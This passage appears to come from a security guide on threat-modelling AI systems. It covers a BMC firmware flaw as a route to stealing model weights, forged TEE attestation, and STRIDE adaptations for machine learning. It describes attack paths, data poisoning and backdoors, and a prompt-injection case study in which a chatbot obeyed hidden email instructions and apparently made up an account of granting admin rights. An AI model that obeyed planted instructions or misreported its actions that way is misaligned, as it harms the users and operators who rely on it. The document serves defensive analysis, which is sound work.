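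The main processors start in stages. UEFI firmware prepares the hardware and loads a boot loader, which loads the core of the operating system, which loads the drivers. With Secure Boot on, each stage checks the signature of the next and stops if the check fails. No earlier stage can check the first one, so the chain must start with something an attacker can't change, called the root of trust. It is usually a small program and a key that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a separate root of trust on Nvidia's accelerators. The accelerator runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and its hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

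Network cards also have firmware. The cards copy data directly into the server's memory, and in AI clusters often into GPU memory, without involving the main processors. Malicious firmware on a card could therefore read any memory the server allows the card to access.

A valid signature shows who released the firmware but not whether it has flaws, so an old version with a known weakness may still start. Secure Boot also proves nothing to anyone outside the server. With attestation, the device calculates a fingerprint, called a measurement, of each piece of firmware as it loads, and signs the list of measurements with a key that should never leave the chip. A model's owner can compare the list with the expected values before sending any weights.

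### CVE-2024-54085

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed the BMC flaw in March 2025. The flaw is in MegaRAC's implementation of Redfish, the interface through which administrators manage servers over a network. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, an attacker who can reach this interface can skip the login and create an administrator account. They can then control the server, replace its firmware, restart it endlessly or damage it by raising its voltages.

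AMI gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the highest possible, in the official record, MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025). The attack is simple and needs no password or user action. The record lists MegaRAC SPx 12 before version 12.7 and 13 before version 13.5 as affected. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US national vulnerability database, adds several NetApp appliances.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE and Asus, and found it in the code of an ASRock Rack device. The HPE model, the Cray XD670, is an AI server with eight Nvidia GPUs. More than a dozen manufacturers use AMI's firmware, so more products are probably affected. Eclypsium also found about 1,000 potentially vulnerable BMCs exposed to the internet.

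At the time of the disclosure, Eclypsium knew of no attacks but warned that an exploit would be easy to write. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation, and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to deal with it. This was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA named neither attackers nor victims, and GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085*, which reproduces the catalogue entry, lists use in ransomware campaigns as unknown. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the flaw to steal a model.

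### From the management network to the weights

An analyst has to put together the path from the BMC to the weights from separate pieces of research. It takes four steps:

1. The attacker reaches the Redfish interface, either over the management network or from the server's own operating system.
2. They skip the login and become an administrator of the BMC.
3. They use the BMC to change how the server starts, which gives them control of its operating system.
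4. They wait for the serving software to load the weights and copy them from memory.

Nvidia's security researchers had already demonstrated the third step by August 2023, using other flaws in MegaRAC (DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023)). They found 18 flaws and wrote nine working exploits. They got into the host without a password through the BMC's remote keyboard and screen. Secure Boot was off on that server, but they confirmed that the BMC could have disabled it by writing directly to the chip that stores the server's settings.

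The fourth step requires no further flaw on an ordinary server. According to an article in ACM Queue, the hypervisor has full access to the GPU's memory unless the GPU is in a protected mode. Restarting the server clears that memory and might alert the operator, but the serving software normally reloads the weights afterwards.

The ratings below are illustrative and cover the complete path. They assume an unpatched BMC, a GPU that is not in its protected mode, and an expert who needs up to a month to reach the weights and copy them unnoticed. The third column describes a customer who rents a complete server from a cloud provider and attacks other servers from it.

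| Factor | BMC open to the internet | Outsider, isolated management network | Customer who rents a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one month: 4 | Up to one month: 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
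| Sum and feasibility | 11, high | 23, low | 11, high |
| Risk value, major impact | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Isolating the management network reduces the outsider's risk value from 4 to 2, but it may not reduce the risk from a customer. An attacker can also exploit the flaw from the server's own operating system, which a customer who rents the complete server controls. If the provider lets that operating system reach the BMC, and lets BMCs reach each other, the customer can enter the management network. Slides from the security conference Black Hat (2026) show that a common BMC chip can share a network connection with the server instead of having its own, so the two networks may also be less separate than they look on a diagram.

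The CVSS score hardly reflects this. Eclypsium gives the flaw 10.0 if attackers can reach the BMC from the internet and 9.4 if they can reach it only from an adjacent network. Annex G's CVSS-based approach separates the two cases better because it doesn't count the harm an attack would do. The exploitability value falls from 3.89 to 2.84 and the feasibility from high to medium, so the risk value for a major impact falls from 4 to 3. But it rates an outsider the same as a paying customer on the same network.

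### Leaving the management controller out

A team that limits the item to the accelerators, the host and the serving software would miss all of these paths and overestimate the controls inside its boundary. It might count Secure Boot as a protection, although the BMC can turn it off. It might also count the IOMMU, which operators normally enable in start-up settings that the BMC can change.

The choice of boundary also explains a small disagreement about the score. An unofficial listing, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives the flaw 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, while Eclypsium calculated 10.0 under the same version. The formula produces 9.8 if the flaw harms only the component that contains it, and 10.0 if the harm spreads to other components. In a TARA, the same choice can determine whether the damage scenario is the loss of a management chip or the loss of the model.

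The team's assumptions about detection and recovery would be wrong too, because an attacker in the BMC may escape ordinary monitoring and survive a reinstallation, as InfoQ (2026) points out. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that malicious BMC firmware could stay on a rented server after the provider had passed it to the next customer. The next customer's weights would then be at risk from someone who no longer rents the server.

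An attacker who only wants to stop a training run doesn't need to enter the host, because they can restart the servers through the BMCs. Eclypsium warns that one attacker could do this to every server on the same management network. This attack path ends at the second step, so it is at least as easy as stealing the weights. If the operator rates weeks of lost training as severe and the feasibility is high, the risk value is 5.

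The item therefore needs to include the BMC, its update route and the management network. This can be awkward because the people who manage the hardware often don't report to the people responsible for security.

### Keeping the weights from the host

A model's owner can block the fourth step with confidential computing, which protects data from the server's own operating system and hypervisor. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor doesn't have, and Nvidia extends the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report, and that the GPU releases its session keys only after the reports pass verification. The weights are then protected on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them.

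Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other. On the older Hopper GPUs, that data is unencrypted, according to *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, a blog post by Chutes, a company that sells confidential GPU computing. Software on the host can't read the data as it crosses the links between Hopper GPUs, but a probe on the circuit board could.

Confidential computing reduces the risk from a compromised BMC only if the owner checks the attestation report before releasing the weights. According to ACM Queue, administrators can switch an H100's protected mode on or off through a separate management interface, and the change takes effect after a reset. An attacker who controls the BMC might be able to do the same, but the attestation report would show the change.

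### Forged attestation for under $1,000

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack on this check that the team first published in October 2025. They built a probe that fits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the data passing through. They spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and an outdated signal recorder. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

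The data they recorded was encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption. For a key K, a memory address a and data P, the processor stores

C = E(K, a, P)

Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same C. An attacker can't decrypt C directly but can recognise it when it appears again. While the processor signs an attestation, it repeatedly looks up values in a table. Chuang and colleagues matched the encrypted values to work out which entries it was using, then derived the secret key from those entries. They needed to record only one signature, but they had to modify the server's operating system so that the relevant data passed through their probe.

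Intel uses that key to vouch for one machine. Chuang and colleagues took it from a machine with Intel's highest trust status and could then use it to sign false attestations on any computer, including one without any protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest server processors, despite a feature that AMD added to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

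Researchers ran a language-model application without any protection while it passed Nvidia's check. They forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. This worked because the software that should connect the GPU to the protected virtual machine runs inside that virtual machine, and only the processor's attestation shows that the software is genuine.

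For a model's owner, the threat scenario is that the wrong party receives the key to the encrypted weights. An attacker can achieve this without touching the owner's servers, by taking the signing key from a server they bought and using it to pose as a safe place to run the model. In the car gateway, giving every car its own keys confined the damage to that car. Each processor here also has its own key, but that does little to limit the damage if the owner's software accepts any genuine processor. In Breier and Hou's terms, the attack defeats a trust anchor. When such an attack has a major impact, the claim that the key is safe needs test results to support it.

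### The operator, the repairer and the owner

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. Intel took the same position on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used probes on older memory. It issued no CVE number for either, arguing that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, so a team that searches only CVE lists will miss them.

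The companies documented the limits, which have a technical reason. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server version can protect a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the encryption in existing processors through an update.

Whether a buyer can accept the exclusion depends on who has the server. The table rates three attackers who repeat the published attack. The illustrative ratings assume that each attacker needs up to a month to build and tune the probe (4 points), expert skill (6), public knowledge (0) and specialised equipment (4). Once the probe is ready, the attack takes three minutes according to an article quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, or about 15 minutes according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation,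 and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Both count as less than a day.

| Attacker | Window of opportunity | Sum and feasibility | Risk value, major impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Unlimited: 0 | 14, medium | 3 |
| Repair contractor | Difficult: 10 | 24, low | 2 |
| Hostile owner | Unlimited: 0 | 14, medium | 3 |

If somebody published ready-made plans and software, and preparation took only a week, the operator and the hostile owner would score 11 points and their risk value would rise to 4. Rating by attack vector would give all three a 1.

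The data-centre operator controls the building, the server and its operating system, so it faces no technical barrier to an attack. A large cloud company would risk its business if customers caught it, but the attack-potential table doesn't include motive. A model's owner can reasonably decide to trust the operator's locks and staff checks. This is a risk shared under a contract, and the owner should record the assumption as a cybersecurity claim. An owner who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator can't exclude the operator from the analysis, because that is the attacker they were worried about.

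A repair contractor has the tools and a reason to open the case, but usually only for a few hours, on a server that isn't running customers' work. They would also need control of the operating system, which an unpatched BMC could provide, so a team that assesses the two weaknesses separately may underestimate the threat from the contractor. Contractors also take away old equipment. One who keeps a discarded server has unlimited time to work on it, and its processor can still sign attestations that pass unless the owner stops accepting that processor.

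The exclusion makes the least sense when the machine's owner is hostile. Some networks pay anyone whose machine passes attestation to run other people's programs. Chuang and colleagues found several such services relying on technology designed for guarded data centres. An attestation shows the type of processor and the software it started with, but not where the processor is or who has physical access to it.

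Some research rests on the same assumption. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes using attestation to prove properties of large AI models, but it excludes memory probes and swapped GPUs from its threat model. A buyer who relies on such a proof also has to check who can open the server.

An attacker can forge attestations without physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The chip derives a different key for each firmware version, so someone with this secret can make a processor running outdated firmware appear up to date.

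Some services now also check the location. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum cryptocurrency, accepts only operators in approved clouds for its BuilderNet service and checks their network addresses as well as their attestations. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A model's owner could keep a list of approved processors, but someone would have to remove each processor from the list when it leaves the building.

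### Caliptra and SPDM

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022. It is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, accelerators and other data-centre chips. Each chip has a secret s. When it starts, Caliptra calculates a fingerprint h of the firmware and derives a signing key from both:

k = f(s, h)

Changing the firmware changes h and therefore the key, so the altered firmware can't sign as the approved version. Because the design is public, outside experts can check it for mistakes. But publishing the code doesn't prove that a particular chip contains it unchanged.

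SPDM, a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines how the components of a server verify each other. The server first requests a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer of a component, such as a network card. It then sends a random number, which the component signs to show that it holds the matching private key. The server can also request signed measurements of the component's firmware, and the two can establish keys to encrypt their later messages. These checks help detect a counterfeit card or one with unapproved firmware.

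Neither would have prevented the flaw in MegaRAC, because the vulnerable firmware was genuine. They could still make unpatched servers easier to find, since a measurement identifies the running version. An operator could then keep the weights off those servers until they are updated.

Caliptra and SPDM help less against forged attestation. Caliptra protects the secret inside the chip, but Chuang and colleagues extracted the key they used from memory outside the chip. SPDM's random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer, but a real GPU in another building can still sign a new answer. To detect this, the owner needs a record of which GPU belongs in which server, and a check that doesn't depend on a processor whose own attestation may be false.

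### What to ask a supplier

A buyer of AI servers can apply evidence levels H0 to H2, as used for the car gateway. A BMC that manages servers with valuable weights belongs at H2, which calls for test results, because an attacker who controls the BMC can defeat Secure Boot, and researchers have published attacks on the same firmware family.

| Supplier's claim | Evidence to ask for | What the buyer should check |
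|---|---|---|
| The firmware is current | List of components and versions, with signed reference measurements | Whether the delivered server reports the same values |
| The BMC resists attack | Independent test of the production firmware | Whether the test covered the login, the update process and the route to the host |
| Customers get fixes quickly | Dates of past updates, including the one for CVE-2024-54085 | The delay between AMI's fix and the supplier's |
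| Attestation protects the weights | Written list of the attackers it excludes | Whether operators, contractors or owners are on that list |

The first check matters on the day of delivery because new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, according to Eclypsium. For the second, Nvidia recommends asking for basic protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. Its researchers found that MegaRAC lacked these protections, which have been normal in other software for years. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. in which independent reviewers examine device firmware. Each short report lists the exact version reviewed, so a buyer can compare it with the server's measurements.

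Outsiders can verify less about the accelerator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs Nvidia's protection from incomplete documents. Only one component, a driver module, was open source, and the researchers could offer only informed guesses about some of the others. A buyer with the same documents can record an argument for the protection but no test results, and would have to ask Nvidia for an evaluation under a confidentiality agreement.

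Test results also apply only to the firmware version tested. AMI fixed a Redfish login bypass in 2023, and Eclypsium found another, CVE-2024-54085, while examining firmware that contained the fix. The buyer therefore needs a right to new test evidence with each major update. The maintenance schedule also needs time to install the update, because patching a BMC means taking the server out of service.

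## STRIDE applied to a machine-learning pipeline

An attacker can tamper with a model's training data, send it inputs chosen to mislead it, or query it enough times to build a copy, all without breaking into the server that runs it. A TARA can rate these attacks only if someone has identified them, and many teams rely on STRIDE to do that. Its six categories (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege) were developed for ordinary software, whose behavior is set by its code rather than learned from data.

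Two groups of researchers have adapted STRIDE to machine learning, and both call the result STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani proposed theirs in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) and extended it in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). The other STRIDE-AI, published in 2026, is unrelated and deals mainly with language models.

### Assets over the life of a model

Mauri and Damiani start from a list of assets, as a TARA does, rather than a data-flow diagram. They follow a model from requirements through data collection, training, tuning and deployment to maintenance, and note what the team produces or uses at each stage. They sort these assets into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts (such as the hardware design). They analyse the threats to data, models and artefacts in detail.

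An asset list distinguishes items that look alike in a diagram. For example, training data and validation data might both appear as data stores. The model learns from the training data, while the team uses the validation data to check the model's progress and stops training when errors on that data start to rise. Someone who alters the validation data can therefore end training too early. According to Mauri and Damiani, altering a single item may be enough.

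To find out how each asset could go wrong, they use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that began in the military and spread to aerospace and other industries. It has four steps:

1. The asset's owner lists its functions, including what it must not do.
2. The team records what each function needs from other assets, which shows how a fault can spread.
3. The team identifies defects that would impair a function (the failure modes), with their causes and effects.
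4. A security analyst works out which threats could bring about each failure.

FMEA doesn't assume an attacker, so it lists accidents and attacks together. For example, raw data might not represent the situations a model will meet because someone sampled it carelessly, or because a company deliberately published biased data in the hope that its competitors would train on it. Someone who asks only what an attacker could do might miss the careless sampling, while a data scientist might never think of the deliberate bias.

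### Six properties with new definitions

Mauri and Damiani redefine the six security properties behind the STRIDE categories for machine learning, so that an analyst can link a failure mode to a property and the property to a threat.

| Property | Definition for machine learning | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Others can verify that the model produced an output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | No unauthorised outsider can change or add to the information used or produced during the model's life | Tampering |
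| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Running the model reveals nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorization | Only authorised people can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

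The definition of availability here is broader than usual. The image-recognition models that GPUHammer ruined with a single bit flip still answered every request, so an ordinary monitor would have reported them as available. Under this definition they were unavailable, so the bit flip counts as both tampering and denial of service.

Confidentiality also has a more formal definition, which covers what a model gives away about its training data. Suppose F is a model trained on a data set f. Take out one entry e, put a random entry r in its place, and train a second model F′ on the result:

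f′ = f − {e} + {r}

If an observer can learn as much about e from F′ as from F, F reveals nothing specific to e. Some models fail this test by design. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, classifies an input by finding the training example most similar to it, so anyone who receives the model also receives its training data.

With these definitions, Mauri and Damiani assign threats to each asset. The table shows some of their results.

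| Asset | How it can fail | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | It doesn't represent the situations the model will meet | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Labelled training data | Someone deletes items, adds false ones or changes labels | Spoofing, tampering |
| Validation data | Altered items distort the measured error | Tampering, denial of service |
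| Model parameters (including the weights) | The model performs badly, or the parameters carry hidden information | Information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Trained model | Real inputs differ too much from the training data | Tampering, denial of service |
| Deployed model | Someone alters it to favour a third party | All six |
| Hardware design | Side channels reveal the parameters | Information disclosure |

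The hardware row is useful because it helps identify attacks like BarraCUDA, which recovered weights from a GPU's electromagnetic radiation. The row for deployed models adds little, because ordinary STRIDE already applies all six threats to any running process. The rows also overlap. A cloud provider worried about Rowhammer would find tampering listed under "trained model" but not under "model parameters", although a bit flip in a weight affects both.

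### From solar panels to a list of threats

Mauri and Damiani test the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors send their readings to data loggers, which sign the readings and pass them to the platform of LIGHT, the energy company. A program there removes identifying details and sends the data to a separate analytics platform, TOREADOR, which trains and runs the model. The predictions go back to LIGHT, whose staff use them to decide which components need maintenance.

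One asset is the stream of labelled training data that LIGHT sends to TOREADOR. The analyst looks up the row for labelled data, which lists spoofing and tampering, and then draws a threat tree for each threat to find out what an attacker would have to do.

In spoofing, an attacker poses as one platform to the other. TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, but if LIGHT's employees log in with only a username and password, an attacker could steal these with a phishing email. The control is to require the second factor and have the platforms authenticate each other.

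In the tampering tree, an attacker either injects false readings or changes the labels on genuine ones. Mauri and Damiani rule out the first branch because the loggers sign each reading. The signatures don't protect the labels, which LIGHT adds later. An attacker who marks readings from failing equipment as normal could therefore teach the model to miss failures.

In their example, Mauri and Damiani don't say how LIGHT should protect the labels. They acknowledge that analysts need help choosing controls and that no catalogue of controls for machine learning existed. LIGHT could sign each reading together with its label before sending it. This would protect the labels on their way to TOREADOR, but not from someone who can change them on LIGHT's platform before it signs them. Signing also wouldn't reveal missing data, which LIGHT could detect by numbering the readings. Mauri and Damiani list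 deletion among the ways labelled data can fail, but leave it out of their simplified tree.

They then score the threats with DREAD.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

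Mauri and Damiani's example of tampering with the trained model is an attacker who makes it run on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. This doubles the response time, so the predictions arrive too late to be useful. It's hard to see why this is tampering rather than denial of service, which the method also lists as a threat to the trained model. This attack gets the highest DREAD score, ahead of changing the training data, which could plant a backdoor. Changing the data scores higher for damage (7 against 6), but DREAD averages damage with four other numbers, as it did for the stolen signing key. Mauri and Damiani recommend DREAD only for quick preliminary assessments.

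### What the solar example leaves out

The 2021 paper lists threats to nine assets in the solar power system, and the 2022 version lists threats to eight data assets. Neither list includes information disclosure. Yet LIGHT has a program that removes details such as a plant's location before the data leaves the company, so confidentiality evidently matters to the company.

The 2021 list assigns two threats to the model's parameters, tampering and repudiation, so nobody using it would consider theft of the model. The general table from 2022 assigns parameters three different threats: information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The same two researchers produced both lists, so other analysts will probably also disagree about which threats apply to the same kind of asset.

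The method allows this because the analyst chooses which properties matter for each asset and doesn't have to justify leaving one out. LIGHT may well not care whether someone steals a program that predicts faults in solar equipment. But a reader of the list can't tell whether the analyst considered theft and dismissed it or forgot it. A TARA team would record the theft as a damage scenario and rate its impact as negligible, so a reviewer could question that rating. Adding this TARA step to the asset list would take little extra work.

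### Microsoft's list of attacks

In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) start from attacks instead of assets. They list eleven attacks on machine learning and, for most of them, give a severity, possible defences and a "traditional parallel", the kind of ordinary security problem the attack resembles. They also provide questions for security reviews, such as how a team would know if someone had poisoned its data. They tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its supplier.

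Microsoft's list of attacks is useful to a security engineer who has never trained a model, but less so for attacks it doesn't include. Mauri and Damiani object that Microsoft doesn't define the security properties the attacks violate. With those definitions, an analyst can look for new ways to violate the properties.

Microsoft hasn't withdrawn the 2019 document, and its more recent *Complete AI threat modeling* still refers readers to it for applications that handle sensitive data. But the company's newer advice focuses more on assets. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, which doesn't mention STRIDE, tells teams to decide first what they are protecting, including things STRIDE has no category for, such as users' trust in the system. It also covers harm without an attacker, such as when people rely on a wrong answer because it sounds convincing.

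Microsoft also advises against ranking risks in very large systems by multiplying impact and likelihood. At two billion interactions a day, a fault that occurs once in a million interactions would occur 2,000 times a day. Microsoft therefore sets priorities by impact alone and uses likelihood to decide how to respond, because people can handle rare failures but frequent ones need an automatic defence. This is a good reason not to call random failures unlikely, but it is less convincing for attack feasibility in a TARA, because a break-in that needs six months and a team of experts doesn't get easier when the model has more users.

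### Where the attacker sits

Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modelling, reviewed Microsoft's documents in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed them but doubted that STRIDE would lead an ordinary analyst to one of the main attacks, adversarial perturbation. Like the patterned road sign that could mislead Tesla's driving model, it relies on a small change δ to an input x that makes the model F give a different answer:

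F(x + δ) ≠ F(x)

Some attacks reverse a model's answer by making an invisible change to its input. Shostack wouldn't expect analysts using STRIDE to discover these attacks without special training. This is plausible, because STRIDE leads analysts to consider whether someone could tamper with an input, but they would already need to know that an invisible change can be enough.

Shostack also criticizes Microsoft for not showing the system under attack. In one of Microsoft's examples, someone adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies a healthy patient as ill. Microsoft says in its taxonomy of failures that the attacker needs no special privileges. But Shostack sketched the system and concluded that even an attacker with a copy of the image can't put the altered version back without permission to write to the hospital's image store. This is ordinary tampering, which the hospital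 can defend against with ordinary access controls.

A diagram of the solar system is just as useful. Changing a reading between the data logger and LIGHT invalidates the signature, but interfering with the sensor doesn't, because the logger signs whatever the sensor reports. The program that removes identifying details may create another gap. If the logger's signature covers those details, it no longer matches once the program removes them, so TOREADOR can't use it to check the readings.

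In a later post, *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, Shostack distinguishes between companies that train their own language model, those that run someone else's, and those that use one over the internet. This distinction quickly shortens the list of threats. A company that only uses a model over the internet has no weights to lose, but it still has to worry about what its users and documents can make the model do.

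Shostack's firm also offers the special training. Novack (2026), in *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, describes a course in which security staff learn how data pipelines work and how models learn before they study any threats. He thinks lists of threats go out of date too quickly to be worth memorising. Novack helped design the course, so he has an interest in saying this, but his view matches what Shostack wrote six years earlier.

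### Jailbreaking as elevation of privilege

*STRIDE-AI*, a 2026 framework by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, returns to data flows. It doesn't cite Mauri and Damiani. The analyst draws the flows from data collection to the model's answers and marks "probabilistic trust boundaries" on them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define the term, but they seem to mean a boundary where security depends on how a model behaves. A model that should refuse a harmful request may refuse it nine times and comply the tenth, whereas a password check gives the same result every time.

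At each boundary, the analyst looks for six threats that correspond to the original categories.

| STRIDE category | Threat to an AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model | A fake service offers free access to a model and records users' code |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model | Someone plants a backdoor in the training data |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where outputs come from | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful answer |
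| Information disclosure | Recovering training data | Repeated queries reveal patients' data |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Some inputs take unusually long to process |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing safety training | A prompt makes the model ignore its restrictions |

The last row treats jailbreaking as elevation of privilege. The comparison works well when the model can take actions. For example, if a chatbot can change customer accounts and someone tricks it by email into making them an administrator, that person has gained a privilege. The usual control is to deny the chatbot permission to create administrators. But if the chatbot can only write text, a jailbreak gives the attacker an answer and no new access to the system. There are no permissions to remove, so the company has to improve the model's training or filter its answers.

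In the framework's only case study, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. It was based on Llama-3-8b, a small language model. After reading an email containing hidden instructions, the chatbot said it had granted someone administrator rights, and it listed what it presented as the user database. The paper doesn't describe any tool that would have let the chatbot change permissions or read a database, so it may have made up both responses.

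They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80 per cent of the attempts succeeded. When they removed formatting from the documents the chatbot read and marked each email as untrusted content, the success rate fell to 15 per cent. Their risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Likelihood fell from 4 to 2 and impact stayed at 5, so the score fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium).

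This is modest evidence for the defences and weaker evidence for the framework. Some of the percentages must be rounded, because 30 attempts per type of attack can't produce a success rate of exactly 85 per cent. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report no test with prompts adapted to the new defences, and they acknowledge that a single test in a sandbox is their main limitation. An analyst with a list of common attacks on chatbots would probably have found the same problem without STRIDE.

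Others have changed STRIDE or replaced it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, adds two categories for AI agents, "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding". The second covers a model that misjudges a situation because it lacks context or because someone has manipulated it, so adversarial inputs fit there. *MATRA* (2026), a framework for AI agents, first assesses the impact on each asset and then uses attack trees to estimate likelihood, which is close to the order of a TARA.

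### Four threats, six categories

A category is most useful when it suggests a control. The table compares how the three frameworks classify four threats to a model.

| Threat | Mauri and Damiani | Marshall and colleagues | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Any of the six, depending on the asset | Elevation of privilege if the attacker chooses the wrong answer, denial of service if any wrong answer will do | Elevation of privilege for jailbreaks, no entry for altered images |
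| Poisoned training data | Mainly spoofing and tampering | Similar to a hacked computer or to denial of service | Tampering |
| Extraction through queries | Information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Tampering or information disclosure, with a question mark | No entry |
| Theft of the weights file | No separate entry | Not among the eleven attacks | No entry |

For adversarial inputs, the STRIDE category helps only if the attacker has to alter something the owner controls. In the X-ray example, "tampering" leads to access controls on the image store. It doesn't help with a sticker on a road sign, because the camera takes a genuine picture of an altered sign. "Elevation of privilege" suggests checking permissions, but the attacker needs none to put an object in front of a camera. Marshall and colleagues recommend defences from machine learning, such as training the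 model on adversarial inputs or comparing its answer to an image with its answer to a simplified version. If the answers differ widely, the image is suspicious.

STRIDE's "tampering" category leads to the right controls for poisoned data if someone changes data that the company already has, because signatures and access controls can prevent or reveal the change. They don't help if the data was bad when the company received it. In one of Microsoft's examples, attackers submit legitimate antivirus software to a malware detector as if it were malicious, so that the detector learns to block it. The attackers use the service as anyone may and don't alter any stored files. Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity, which excludes changes by *unauthorised* outsiders, doesn't clearly cover this attack. The company has to check where its data comes from and whether it looks unusual, which the word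 "tampering" alone wouldn't suggest.

Extraction through queries is information disclosure, but the usual controls for that category are encryption and access restrictions, and a paying customer is entitled to the model's answers. A simple model shows how those answers give it away. Suppose the solar company's model took nine readings, x₁ to x₉, and calculated the probability p of a failure with logistic regression, a common statistical method. Then

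ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b

The customer chooses the readings and receives p, so each query gives one equation. Ten suitable queries are enough to calculate the ten unknowns (nine weights and the constant b). Large neural networks have far too many weights for this, but an attacker can train their own model on the answers. The copy has different weights but may behave similarly, and the attacker can use it to develop adversarial inputs without querying the original again.

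The equation also shows why it helps to return rounded probabilities, a defence that Marshall and colleagues recommend. If the service reports 0.73 instead of 0.7311, the equations are only approximately correct and the attacker needs more queries. Honest customers rarely need the extra digits. Limiting the number of queries helps for the same reason. An analyst can find both controls by understanding how extraction works, but not from the label "information disclosure" alone.

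The information disclosure category works best for theft of the weights file, where someone reads a secret they have no right to read. Encryption and strict access rules are the obvious response. But none of the three frameworks gives this theft its own entry, perhaps because it resembles ordinary data theft. Taken literally, Mauri and Damiani's definition of confidentiality excludes it, because the definition covers only what a model reveals while it runs, and a thief can copy the file without running the model. Microsoft's review questions do cover what would happen if someone stole the model. Marshall and colleagues warn that attacking the software underneath a model is still easier than attacking the model itself, so a team that uses an AI-specific list also needs an ordinary STRIDE analysis.

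Even then, the category "information disclosure" doesn't specify the attacker's route. It covers an attacker who steals a signing key, one who has compromised the management controller, and a customer who sends queries. Each calls for different controls, so the analyst needs an attack path to choose the right ones.

### How complete and consistent the results are

Researchers have measured how well people use STRIDE, though mostly on ordinary systems. They usually measure how many valid threats an analyst finds per hour, what share of the reported threats are correct (precision), and what share of the existing threats the analyst finds (recall). Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured all three with 57 master's students in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. The students found relatively few threats per hour, according to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022).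 Recall is the hardest to measure because it requires a complete list of threats to compare with. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov note in *ThreMoLIA* (2025) that there is still no agreed benchmark for the quality of a threat model.

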